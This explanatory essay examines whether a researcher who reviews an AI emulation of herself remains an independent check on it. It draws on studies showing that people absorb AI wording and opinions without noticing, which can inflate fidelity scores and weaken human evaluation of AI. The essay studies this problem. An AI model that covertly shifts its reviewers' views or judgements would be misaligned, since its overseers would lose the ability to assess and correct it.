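# Whether researchers who review their own AI emulations remain an independent check on them

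## Why would a living researcher be used to check an emulation of that researcher?

An emulated researcher, or emulation, is an AI system built to produce the work that one particular living person, the original, would produce. Fidelity is how closely the emulation's work matches what the original would have produced. It is hard to measure because nobody has a record of what a researcher would have written but didn't. The obvious remedy is to ask the original, who can either read what the emulation wrote and say whether it is right, or answer the same question separately so that someone can compare the two answers.

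Using a living researcher to check their emulation depends on the researcher not changing. If reading a lot of the emulation's work changes how the researcher writes or what they believe, the two will agree more, and an observer who sees only the agreement will conclude that the emulation has improved.

### Proposals to multiply researchers

Most proposals for emulated researchers come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than their overseers. Few people have a record of good work in the field, but an emulation of one of them could run in thousands of copies at once, each thinking faster than a person.

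*Project “MIRI as a Service”*, a proposal posted online by March 2023, gives the plainest description of how to emulate a researcher. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field.) The proposal suggests fine-tuning (further training) the best available language model on everything the researcher has ever written, and doing so again whenever a better model comes out. Users could then ask the resulting "digital replica", at any hour, how a supposed solution to alignment might go terribly wrong. The proposal justifies trusting the replica because it approximates an upload of the researcher's actual mind, which would be better but which nobody can yet make.

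Other advocates of imitation argue that emulated researchers will do no worse than the researchers would have done themselves. The goal of training is simple (predict what this person would write), and a system that reaches it is about as trustworthy as the person. A bolder argument starts from a thought experiment in which someone's brain is scanned and an exact copy is run at high speed. The copy would outperform the person while caring about the same things, so at least one kind of powerful AI can share at least one person's values. Training a system to imitate that person ever more closely might gradually achieve the same result without a brain scan.

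Both arguments assume that the imitation is good, but it may not be. A language model learns to predict text like its training data, whereas alignment research is useful when it is new. The emulation therefore has to predict what the researcher would write on questions they have never addressed, and success on old essays is weak evidence that it can. A copy made once also goes out of date as the researcher learns. Supporters of the idea therefore tend to want the living researcher available to answer an occasional question and confirm that the predictions are still accurate. A reader of *Project “MIRI as a Service”* suggested making this a standard by putting the same questions to both, measuring how far the answers differ, and having the researcher rate how good a substitute the model is.

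Why not ask a colleague instead? Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, a test of research judgement from the AI company Anthropic, give a reason. They had ten safety researchers score 135 AI-written research proposals, with four researchers to each proposal. On first impressions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. If experts agree that rarely, a colleague's opinion of the emulation's text is mostly information about the colleague. (These were judgements about which projects deserve doing. A colleague could certainly catch a wrong proof.)

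### How good the imitations are

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, built a benchmark from the publications of 217 AI researchers. They sorted each researcher's first-author papers by topic and held back the most recent topic. A model received the earlier work and had to produce the reasoning behind a paper on the new topic, from the background and motivation through to the solution. Another model scored the result against the real paper on a five-point scale. Giving the model the right researcher's history instead of a random other researcher's raised the score for similarity of meaning slightly, by 0.13 to 0.19 points.

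Three senior doctoral students also read a sample of the outputs and found that the researcher's way of thinking had been successfully transferred in 0 to 4% of cases. Mostly they saw copies of the researcher's earlier methods or failed attempts at something deeper. The exact figures are probably out of date, since newer models have overtaken those tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5. Another result may stay relevant longer. When Gu and colleagues trained one small model, Llama 3.1, on all the researchers together, its word overlap with the real papers rose from about 22 to 28 on a standard measure, but its rating for keeping to the author's basic premises fell from 3.03 to 2.81. A system can sound more like someone while its reasoning resembles theirs less, and a researcher who judges their own emulation partly by how it sounds might well approve the text. Gu and colleagues used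 the published papers as their standard and did not ask the living researchers to judge the outputs.

Research taste is no easier to predict. The finished version of TASTE contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the task is to pick the one in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues put expert accuracy at 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%, and every other model they tested, including releases up to about August 2026, was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When shown examples of earlier preferences, the models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher likes, a shortcut similar to the one Gu and colleagues found. However, TASTE does not test the emulation of a named person, since its labels represent the judgement of experienced researchers in general.

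AI companies already run automated researchers that do not emulate any particular person. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception, and judged each fix by its benchmark score. On all seven faults for which experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues chose problems that could be scored partly because flawed human judgement can let errors through on work that is harder to measure. Emulations are attractive for that harder-to-measure work, where a person's judgement is the only standard available.

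### Academics who have read their own imitations

A few living people have already been compared with emulations of themselves. Schwitzgebel and his co-workers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett (Schwitzgebel 2023). They put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without selecting for quality. Readers had to find Dennett's answer among the five. Experts on Dennett did better than chance but much worse than the team had expected, which Schwitzgebel called surprising in his blog post *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022).

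One attraction of emulating Dennett was that he was alive, so the team could ask him what he thought of the generated answers. Strasser, a team member, pointed out that they could not do this with Kant, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. Dennett was also involved in building the model. In *Limits and risks of GPT-3 applications*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel compared several ways of fine-tuning in consultation with him. Dennett wrote his ten answers before the model produced its own, so the model's answers to those questions could not have influenced his.

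In *AUTOGEN*, Mann, Earp and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3, each on the earlier papers of a different co-author, and a fourth on the papers of all three. They found the output more uneven than plain GPT-3's but often better, including in style and new ideas. This was an informal evaluation by people reading imitations of themselves. Later, in a reply to critics titled *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, they let one of the models write the closing sentence and added that "we endorse its conclusion". The sentence recommends co-creation between academics and AI, as the rest of the reply does. The model may have captured their view, or it may just have produced something they found agreeable.

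The same reply holds that a text counts as a person's own once that person has reviewed and affirmed it, even if not a word changes. This is a sensible rule about responsibility but a problem for measurement, because each endorsement adds some of the emulation's text to the record of what the original thinks. Erler, one of the critics, warned of "a self-reinforcing feedback loop" in which language models increasingly shape the topics academics choose, and perhaps their answers too. The reply treats this as more of a worry for generic models than for personalised ones. Some of the same authors also want the reader to change. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, by Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, proposes personalised models as moral advisers that would assist with "self-creation".

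Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) is the fullest current plan. Branwen, a writer with an unusually large online archive, describes how to build a model of himself and has founded a startup on the idea. He finds today's chatbots bad at imitating him and "can scarcely bear to read" their style. That counts against the worry, at least for now, since people seldom set out to copy prose they dislike. But the plan aims for text that only its owner can judge to be "what I would have said—but better", and an owner who thinks that has good reason to adopt it. Branwen writes less than one good piece a month and hopes the model will produce one to three a day, so he would be reading about thirty to ninety of its pieces for every one he now writes.

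### One round of blind review

In a round, the emulation produces work, the original researcher reviews it, and somebody records a score. In blind review, nobody tells the researcher whether they or the emulation wrote a text, which guards against reviewers scoring a text higher or lower because a machine wrote it.

Suppose the emulated researcher studies deception in language models. A colleague drafts twenty questions like those she deals with every week, such as whether an experiment is worth running or which step of an argument is weakest. She and the emulation each answer all twenty. A month later, when she has forgotten her exact phrasing, her colleague gives her one answer to each question, ten of hers and ten of the emulation's, shuffled and in the same format. She marks whether she would sign each one and writes down what is wrong with those she rejects.

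Suppose the researcher would sign nine of her own ten answers and six of the emulation's ten. The emulation's fidelity score is then six out of ten, which measures how often its output agrees with her verdicts. Her own score of nine is also worth recording, because people contradict some of their earlier answers when asked the same question again, and it would be unfair to hold the emulation to a consistency that she lacks. A colleague can also compute a different score by comparing the emulation's answers with the ones the researcher wrote. The researcher's corrections go into the next training run.

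The emulation is scored against a reference, which is the researcher's verdicts in one of these scores and her written answers in the other. Both come from the same person, and after ten rounds she has read a hundred of the emulation's answers. Blinding hides who wrote each text, but she still reads it, and without a label she has no cue to guard against its influence.

### What absorption would do to each of the original's jobs

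Absorption is when the original researcher becomes more like the emulation as a result of reading its output. The baseline for measuring it is the researcher's style, views and judgement before reading any of that output. The researcher did three jobs in the round described above, and absorption would spoil each in a different way.

Suppose an emulation habitually recommends a larger dataset where the researcher it emulates would once have asked for a cleaner one. When she reviews its text in the first round, she deletes the advice. By the eighth, she has seen it so often that it seems reasonable, and she approves it. The emulation's score has risen even though the emulation hasn't changed.

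Fresh answers can also mislead, even though the researcher writes them without the emulation's text in front of her. If she has started recommending larger datasets unprompted, her answers will match the emulation's, and the match will look more impressive because she worked separately. An auditor who sees both scores rise may think each confirms the other, when both rose for the same reason. TASTE had a partial protection against this mistake. Its researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and then revised their judgements, but Baig and colleagues checked the revised judgements against the other pair, so two people who had merely persuaded each other would have gained nothing. A researcher working alone with her emulation lacks this protection because there is no other pair to check against.

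The damage goes further when the researcher's job is to supply training data, because the emulation really does become more like the person she is now. She picked up her taste for larger datasets from the model, then passed it back in new training data that records it as her own.

*Guardian Angels* gives all three jobs to the owner, who judges the output, answers the model's questions, and endorses or edits answers that then join the training text. Branwen also suggests tuning the model to predict writing withheld from its training, such as his recent comments. This helps prevent mere memorising, but once the system is in use, he will have written those comments after reading its output. He recognises that the model's values might drift, and proposes keeping the drift slow and asking the owner whenever there is doubt, which works as long as the owner's values aren't drifting too.

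### The chain from reading to a higher score

Reading an emulation's text can inflate its fidelity score only if the original researcher adopts something from the text and that change lasts, goes unnoticed, and raises the score.

Any of these steps can fail to happen. If the researcher picks up a phrase while reviewing but drops it by the next round, the next score isn't affected. If she notices that her views have shifted, she can say so, but this helps only if the scorer adjusts for it. Even a lasting, unnoticed change doesn't affect the score if the questions don't cover it. The researcher may also move away from the emulation. If a caricature of her style irritates her, she may start to avoid that style, and the score will fall although the emulation is no worse.

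Researchers also often change their minds after reading their colleagues' work, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them as judges. But an emulation, unlike a colleague, is graded by how well it agrees with the researcher.

No published study appears to have recorded researchers' baselines, taken them through many rounds with their own emulations and measured how far they moved. The evidence on the separate steps comes from people who read AI output for other reasons, such as writers using an assistant, doctors using a diagnostic model and workers labelling data. A researcher reading their own emulation could be influenced less or more than these people, because the emulation's text already resembles the researcher's own. That resemblance leaves less to pick up but makes whatever is picked up harder to notice.

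## Do people take over the wording of AI text, and does it stay with them?

Of the things people can take over from AI, wording is the easiest to measure, because a program can count words. Writing assistants can also shift people's opinions, which have to be measured with questionnaires. In classification tasks, people can keep making a model's mistakes after they stop using it, and measuring such effects on judgement requires tests with known answers.

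Carry-over is an effect of AI text that remains when a person later works without it. It is better evidence that the person has adopted a chatbot's wording than finding the chatbot's typical words in their text, since they may have pasted those in.

### A picture game with planted words

The cleanest test is an experiment with 496 people, which Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) report in the 2026 version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. Each participant played twelve turns of a guessing game with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On each turn, the participant looked at six pictures, read the chatbot's description of one and guessed which one it described. The game then revealed the right picture, and the participant described it aloud.

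Yakura and colleagues had secretly instructed the chatbot to use certain words. They drew up pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "to fix" and "to repair", and randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that always used one word of each pair or to one that always used the other. Participants encountered nine planted words, four times each. Because assignment was random, a general preference for "cup" would appear in both groups, so a difference between the groups must come from the chatbot.

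During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and its synonym 17% of the time. Some descriptions contained both words or neither. This alone would not be surprising, since people copy each other's words in ordinary conversation, and in a game it helps if both players call a thing by the same name.

The next stage removed that reason for copying. Participants spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and then, with no chatbot present, described new pictures for an imaginary future player. They still preferred the chatbot's words, by 58% to 23%. Finally, they saw both words of each pair next to a picture and chose the one they would rather use. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with about half the time expected from an uninfluenced group. This gap (63% against 37%) is smaller than in free description, so seeing the alternative may have brought back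 some of people's own preferences, but a researcher writing a fresh answer does not see the alternative.

When asked whether anything had struck them about the chatbot's language, only 15 of the 496 participants mentioned its word choices. So the condition that people don't notice what they absorb seems easy to meet for single words.

Yakura and colleagues explain the result by entrenchment, an idea from the psychology of language. Each encounter with a word strengthens the memory of it, so the word comes to mind more readily the next time the speaker needs one with that meaning. Speakers don't choose the word deliberately, because in fluent speech they have no time to compare synonyms. If the explanation is right, a researcher will pick up words from a text even when she knows her emulation wrote it, and she will pick up more the more she reads.

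Three minutes is too short to establish that, however, because people tend to keep repeating a word they have just used for a while, whether or not their vocabulary has changed for good. Yakura and colleagues describe their result as an early signal. Two other things suggest that the effect would be weaker in a researcher who reviews her emulation. The participants had spoken many of the planted words aloud during the game, so they had practised them as well as read them. And hardly anyone has strong feelings about "mug" and "cup", whereas a researcher who has argued for years that "deception" is the wrong word for what language models do is unlikely to drop the point because her emulation uses the word.

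### "Delve" in unscripted speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words conspicuously often. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word "delve" rose about 380-fold. Yakura and colleagues used such words to look for effects on people's speech over years instead of minutes. They transcribed podcasts, because speakers can't paste AI text into a live conversation, and kept 824,634 episodes that a classifier had labelled as spontaneous.

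To measure ChatGPT's effect, Yakura and colleagues estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. They used the synthetic-control method, which bases this estimate on other words. They looked for words whose popularity had moved in step with that of "delve" during the six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They excluded its closest synonyms, which people might have replaced with "delve", and words that ChatGPT itself overuses or underuses. They then built the weighted average of the remaining words that best tracked "delve" over those six years, and continued it past the release. The estimated effect is the difference between this average and how often people actually said "delve".

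In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was used about 44% more than estimated between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. Yakura and colleagues repeated the calculation for a hundred other words, and none departed from its estimate as sharply. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly declined. When the team replaced the real release date with each of 28 earlier dates, the rise disappeared.

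The method's weak point is its assumption that ChatGPT didn't affect the use of the comparison words. Yakura and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee this, because a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use could in principle affect every word.

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample of all categories. Yakura and colleagues suspect that speakers began to avoid the word once the media had made it a famous sign of AI writing. Less exposure to the word does not seem to fully explain the drop. GPT-5 uses "delve" less than people do, but less exposure should only have returned the word to its old level, and the words that ChatGPT avoids have not generally declined in speech. Use of some less notorious words,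 including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", has stayed elevated.

This is evidence that people can reverse a habit of wording when somebody points it out. But newspapers don't write about the verbal habits of a researcher's own emulation, so she may not have them pointed out to her.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, are more cautious about the cause. They compared 22.1 million words of unscripted talk from 17 science and technology podcasts, about half from before 2022 and half from after. Twenty words associated with AI became roughly a quarter more common on average, while 87 of their synonyms hardly changed in frequency. But "realm" and "crucial" became rarer. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the other team's figure, but the rise was not statistically significant because speakers had used the word only a few dozen times in each period.

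Anderson and colleagues decline to attribute the rise to chatbots, because "there is no counterfactual". Many of the words were already becoming more common in writing before ChatGPT, which may have learned them from that trend and then amplified it. The synthetic-control method partly addresses this, since its estimate accounts for whatever trend a word was already following. But neither team knew which speakers had used a chatbot, or how much, so they can't rule out that a podcast host picked up "delve" from a colleague.

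Anderson and colleagues say that a stronger causal claim would require following individual speakers over time and recording how much AI text each one encountered and how their vocabulary changed. They call this extremely difficult. It would be fairly easy for a researcher with an emulation, because the review process already records every text she has read.

Even heavy exposure seems to change only a small part of a vocabulary. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tracked 14,484 common words through 2.5 million scientific papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words surged, including "underscore" and "establish"; 71 rose and then dropped; and 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". Vocabulary changed most in computer science and hardly at all in mathematics.

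Bekkerman and colleagues call the affected vocabulary negligible compared with the tens of millions of different words in the papers. That comparison makes the effect look too small, since most of those words must be very rare. Among the common words they tested, about 7% were affected. But models wrote some passages in those papers, so the share of words that scientists have adopted themselves is presumably lower. A change of this size would barely affect a fidelity score that compares the meaning of two answers, though it might affect one that counts shared words.

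### Writing with the suggestion in view

A researcher reviewing her emulation reads whole answers on her own subject, which exposes her to more AI wording than nine planted words would. Welzel and Vincent (2026) tested a situation closer to hers in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and write two pieces about it, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. They measured how similar each piece was to the suggestion for that task, even if the writer had never seen it. The pieces written without the suggestion serve as a baseline, which is necessary because any two texts about the same story will share some words.

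Seeing the suggestion raised the overlap in vocabulary from 0.093 to 0.108, where 1 means the two texts use exactly the same set of words. The texts also became more alike in grammatical structure and in positive or negative tone. Similarity of meaning rose too, but that increase could be due to chance. Participants tended to say the suggestion gave them direction, and fewer mentioned its wording.

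Most of the effect came from the task in which the AI supplied a full answer. When it supplied an outline in the other task, only the tone shifted. Welzel and Vincent always paired the full answer with an analytical task and the outline with a creative one, so the type of task may explain part of the difference. If the format does matter, reviewers could not easily reduce the effect by switching to outlines, because an emulation that only produced outlines would be of little use.

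Writers also seem to move towards the model's defaults. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces on topics such as their favourite food and festival. Some of them had automatic suggestions from GPT-4o, which favoured pizza, sushi and Christmas. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans, and some described their own festivals as an outsider might.

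About half of the text in the Indian participants' assisted essays came straight from the suggestions, so the suggestions may have changed the essays without changing how the participants write. Agarwal and colleagues did not test what the participants wrote afterwards. The result still suggests checking whether researchers absorb habits of the general model underneath an emulation, some of which will probably survive the fine-tuning. A researcher already has the habits that her emulation copies correctly, so she can absorb only the general model's defaults and the emulation's mistakes about her.

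### After the assistant is gone

Two experiments took the assistant away and tested people again days or weeks later, with different results.

In the earlier study, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*When ChatGPT is gone*, 2024) brought 61 students into a laboratory for seven days. Each day the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and proposed solutions to a product-design problem. About half had ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. Everyone worked without it on the first and last days, and a month later they all listed uses for a sponge.

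Students with access to ChatGPT produced better ideas than the other group, but their ideas were also more alike. Their advantage in quality disappeared when they lost the tool, but a month later their ideas were still, or once again, more alike. The average similarity between lists was then 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The ChatGPT group's lists also shared more exact strings of text.

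There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The difference between the groups was only 0.03 on the seventh day, one day after the students had last used ChatGPT, and it had doubled by the thirtieth. If a habit were wearing off, the difference would shrink. Similarity scores also compare answers in pairs, and one student with commonplace ideas appears in many pairs, so a group of about thirty can look alike by chance more easily than the number of comparisons suggests.

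Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They let half of the students use AI. A week later, all the students wrote another essay on the same topic without AI, answering a different question.

A commercial detector classified 6.6% of the text in the first essays by students without AI as machine-written. The share was 22.2 percentage points higher for the group with AI. A week later, the difference was 0.7 points, indistinguishable from zero. In both sessions, the AI group's essays were no more similar to one another than the other group's were.

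The detector's result is only limited reassurance that a researcher would remain an independent check on her emulation. Such a detector is designed to identify machine-written passages without flagging human writers, so a good one should classify a student's own essay as human-written even if she had picked up a dozen of ChatGPT's phrases. A week later, graders who didn't know which students had used AI rated the AI group's unaided essays about a quarter of a standard deviation higher for style and clarity. Those students may have explained the topic better because they understood it better, but the rating shows that writing can change without a detector finding anything.

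The two experiments also differ in how much AI text people read. Liu and colleagues gave their students AI text for five days. Contractor and Reyes gave theirs half an hour. About 30% of that group never opened the ChatGPT account provided, and 61% of those who used AI had it explain things but not write for them. Reviewing an emulation over many rounds is more like the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and it lasts longer.

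Earlier experiments had found that AI help makes people's work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), for example, writers who received story ideas from a language model wrote better stories that resembled each other more. Contractor and Reyes's students wrote essays that didn't converge even while the AI was available, so there was no similarity to carry over. Contractor and Reyes suggest that the task explains the difference, because brainstorming tends to converge on the same popular AI ideas, whereas an essay question leaves room for many good answers. A researcher's weekly questions are probably somewhere in between. Whether an experiment is worth running is an open question, but an emulation that answers it every week may well have a stock reply that is easy to remember.

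A third difference is in what the two teams measured, though neither measure suits emulations. Both teams asked whether the members of a group had become more like each other, which makes sense when they all use the same chatbot. But each researcher would be reading text from a different emulation. If ten researchers drifted towards their own emulations, they might still be as different from each other as before, and a measure of group similarity would not detect the change.

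*The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a measure for individuals, the Idiolect Erasure Rate. (An idiolect is one person's way of using language.) A program first learns to recognise a set of authors from their own writing. An AI assistant then rewrites other messages by the same authors, and the rate is the resulting drop in the program's accuracy, in percentage points. Because the measure uses text that an AI has rewritten, it does not show, as it stands, whether AI wording carries over into people's unaided writing. One could adapt it by giving the program a researcher's unaided writing from before and after several rounds of review. The program would have to learn to tell her from her emulation, though. If it had only learned to tell her from other people, it might well attribute the emulation's text to her, and it would then miss any shift in her wording towards the emulation's.

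### Text that sounds like its reader

All these participants read text in a style that was not their own. The closest study to an experiment on emulations is *Who Owns the Text?* by Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026). They gave 176 people three writing tasks: an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma. Suggestions appeared only on request and were at most a sentence long. For half of the participants, GPT-4o first summarised the style of a short sample of their writing in five features, such as tone and sentence structure, and the suggestions imitated those features.

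Afterwards, participants rated how far each text felt like their own on a seven-point scale. Ratings were about one point lower for the AI-assisted proposal and 0.85 points lower for the AI-assisted cover letter than for the unaided email. When the AI imitated the participant's style, ratings rose by 0.43 points, and the share of the final text that came from the AI rose by about five percentage points, from roughly 30%. Quality does not explain these increases, because raters scored the personalised texts no higher than the others.

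Zhang and colleagues built this imitation from five features of a short sample. An emulation trained on everything a researcher has written would sound far more like her. If the trend continues, she would accept more of its sentences than an ordinary chatbot's and be less inclined to see them as foreign. This matters most in blind review, where she must rely largely on whether a text sounds like something she would say.

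The trend may not continue, because Zhang and colleagues tested only one, fairly weak degree of personalisation, and a very close imitation might irritate people or make them suspicious. Their participants also had a document to finish and could save effort by accepting a sentence, whereas a reviewer's task is to find fault. Zhang and colleagues never had people write again without the assistant, so the five points measure how readily people accept text in front of them, not whether they keep using its wording afterwards.

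A closer imitation gives the researcher less new wording to take over, but a larger share of its errors can still disappear from its fidelity score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary chatbot would phrase 40 things in a hundred differently from her, and that over several months she takes over a tenth of these differences, or four phrases. Her emulation would phrase only ten things differently, but she takes over a fifth of them, or two phrases, because they sound like her. By a simple count, the emulation has influenced her half as much as the chatbot. But a fidelity score measures how far the emulation is from the researcher, and that distance has fallen from ten to eight. Although nobody has corrected the emulation, a fifth of its phrasing errors have disappeared from the score, compared with a tenth for the chatbot.

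## Do people take over the opinions in AI text?

A researcher's opinions affect her verdict on her emulation's work more than her vocabulary does, so a change in her opinions would distort the fidelity score more than a change in her vocabulary would.

### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that a writing assistant can shift its users' opinions. The team asked 1,506 Americans to reply, in at least five sentences, to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest used an editor that suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing, which they could accept word by word. The suggestions came from GPT-3, which the team had secretly prompted to praise social media for half of these people and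 to criticise it for the others.

People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is usually considered a small effect. Even among participants who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were lopsided, and only about 20% thought it had influenced them.

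Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because people who have just stated a view tend to stick to it. These answers were skewed too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Participants were assigned an assistant at random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions. The most likely explanation is that the assistants had changed how people remembered their earlier views. A researcher who wants to know whether her emulation has changed her mind therefore needs a written record of her earlier views, because she can't rely on her memory of them.

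Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and co-workers took such a record in one of the two experiments they published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and some saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions.

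In the second experiment, 1,097 people stated their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 suggested text with a liberal slant on some topics and a conservative slant on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

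In the first experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. In the second, people who saw the suggestions moved towards the AI's position from the opinions they had given weeks earlier, while the unaided group did not move. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant said its suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

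In the second experiment, the team told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," team member Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Warnings have partly worked in a medical task, however.

Roughly 30% of people in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This matters for review because a researcher's main defence against a bad answer is to reject it. People who refuse every suggestion may differ from the whole unaided group they were compared with. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that was also true here, those who refused everything started further from the AI's position than average, which would make a shift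 harder to see.

Both teams measured opinions in the same session as the writing. They did not test whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use, which a researcher in her tenth round would need to know.

### Reading compared with co-writing

In the first of Williams-Ceci's experiments, the list of arguments changed people's opinions less than the suggestions did. This is mildly reassuring about review, because a researcher usually reads her emulation's answers in finished form, like the list.

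Text labeled as AI-written can still change readers' opinions. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted their views by almost ten percentage points. Some messages were labeled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. Most people believed the labels, but the labels made no difference to how persuasive the messages were. If researchers react the same way, telling them which answers came from the emulation would not protect them from being persuaded, so withholding that information in a blind review sacrifices less than it seems to.

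A researcher who only marks whether she would sign an answer is in much the same position as the people who read the list. Branwen's plan also allows her to edit an answer until she can sign it, which is closer to co-writing because she is building on the emulation's argument.

How much this matters depends on why co-writing shifts opinions, which the experiments could not establish. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they wrote, to avoid feeling inconsistent. They may infer their opinion from what they wrote. Or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards.

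The first two explanations suggest that endorsing an answer would move the researcher's views towards the emulation's, and that writing down her objections would move them further away. The third suggests that she could be influenced just by thinking an argument through. People who accepted none of the AI's text still shifted their opinions, which seems to support the third explanation. This isn't conclusive, because they may have put the AI's arguments into their own words.

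### Judging an idea instead of having one

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what people do while suggestions keep appearing. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then showed each person a replay of the session and asked what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

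The participants began with their own memories, such as friends they had made during the pandemic. When a suggestion appeared, they stopped to decide whether they agreed with it. They often kept suggestions they found acceptable, then added examples from their own lives. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete whatever they wanted, but the assistant determined which ideas they got to judge.

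Suggestions sometimes influenced participants who rejected them. Two participants disliked the assistant's suggestions so much that they argued against them, and so wrote about a topic the assistant had introduced.

The logs fit this account. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that their essay covered it were about four times as high, and the odds that the text they typed themselves covered it were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association probably runs in the other direction, because an assistant that continues people's sentences will suggest more about bullying to someone already writing about it. Bhat and colleagues accept that their evidence is not strictly causal. But people were assigned an assistant at random, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and loneliness than the unaided group, so the suggestions must have had some effect on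 the choice of topics.

A researcher who is asked whether she would sign an emulation's answer is in the same position as these writers. Suppose the emulation is asked which step of an argument is weakest and answers that the sample is too small. The sample is rather small, so she signs. Had she not seen that answer, she would have pointed out that the experiment had no control group. Her verdict is honest and she has not changed her mind, but the fidelity score now counts an answer she would not have given as a match. If sample size is the first thing she thinks of when a similar question comes up next month, the emulation has also influenced her thinking.

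According to Science News, Naaman avoids the problem in his own work by writing down his thoughts before turning to AI. A researcher can do the same by answering every question before seeing the emulation's answers, but only her first-round answers will be free of its influence.

The researcher may also read less carefully in later rounds. Two of the people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed came to trust the assistant after a few sentences and started accepting suggestions without reading to the end. Three others found it a constant nuisance. One of them, a trained writer, complained that the suggestions almost never matched the direction of the writing. Researchers might well react the same way to an ordinary assistant, but an emulation is supposed to take the writing in the direction its original would.

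### Approving text in one's own name

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested how carefully people check text that is meant to express their own views. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults rated how far they agreed with three political proposals, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A language model then produced another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the finished text. Participants had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, then choose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

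Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. About half the time, they said this was because it reflected their opinion better.

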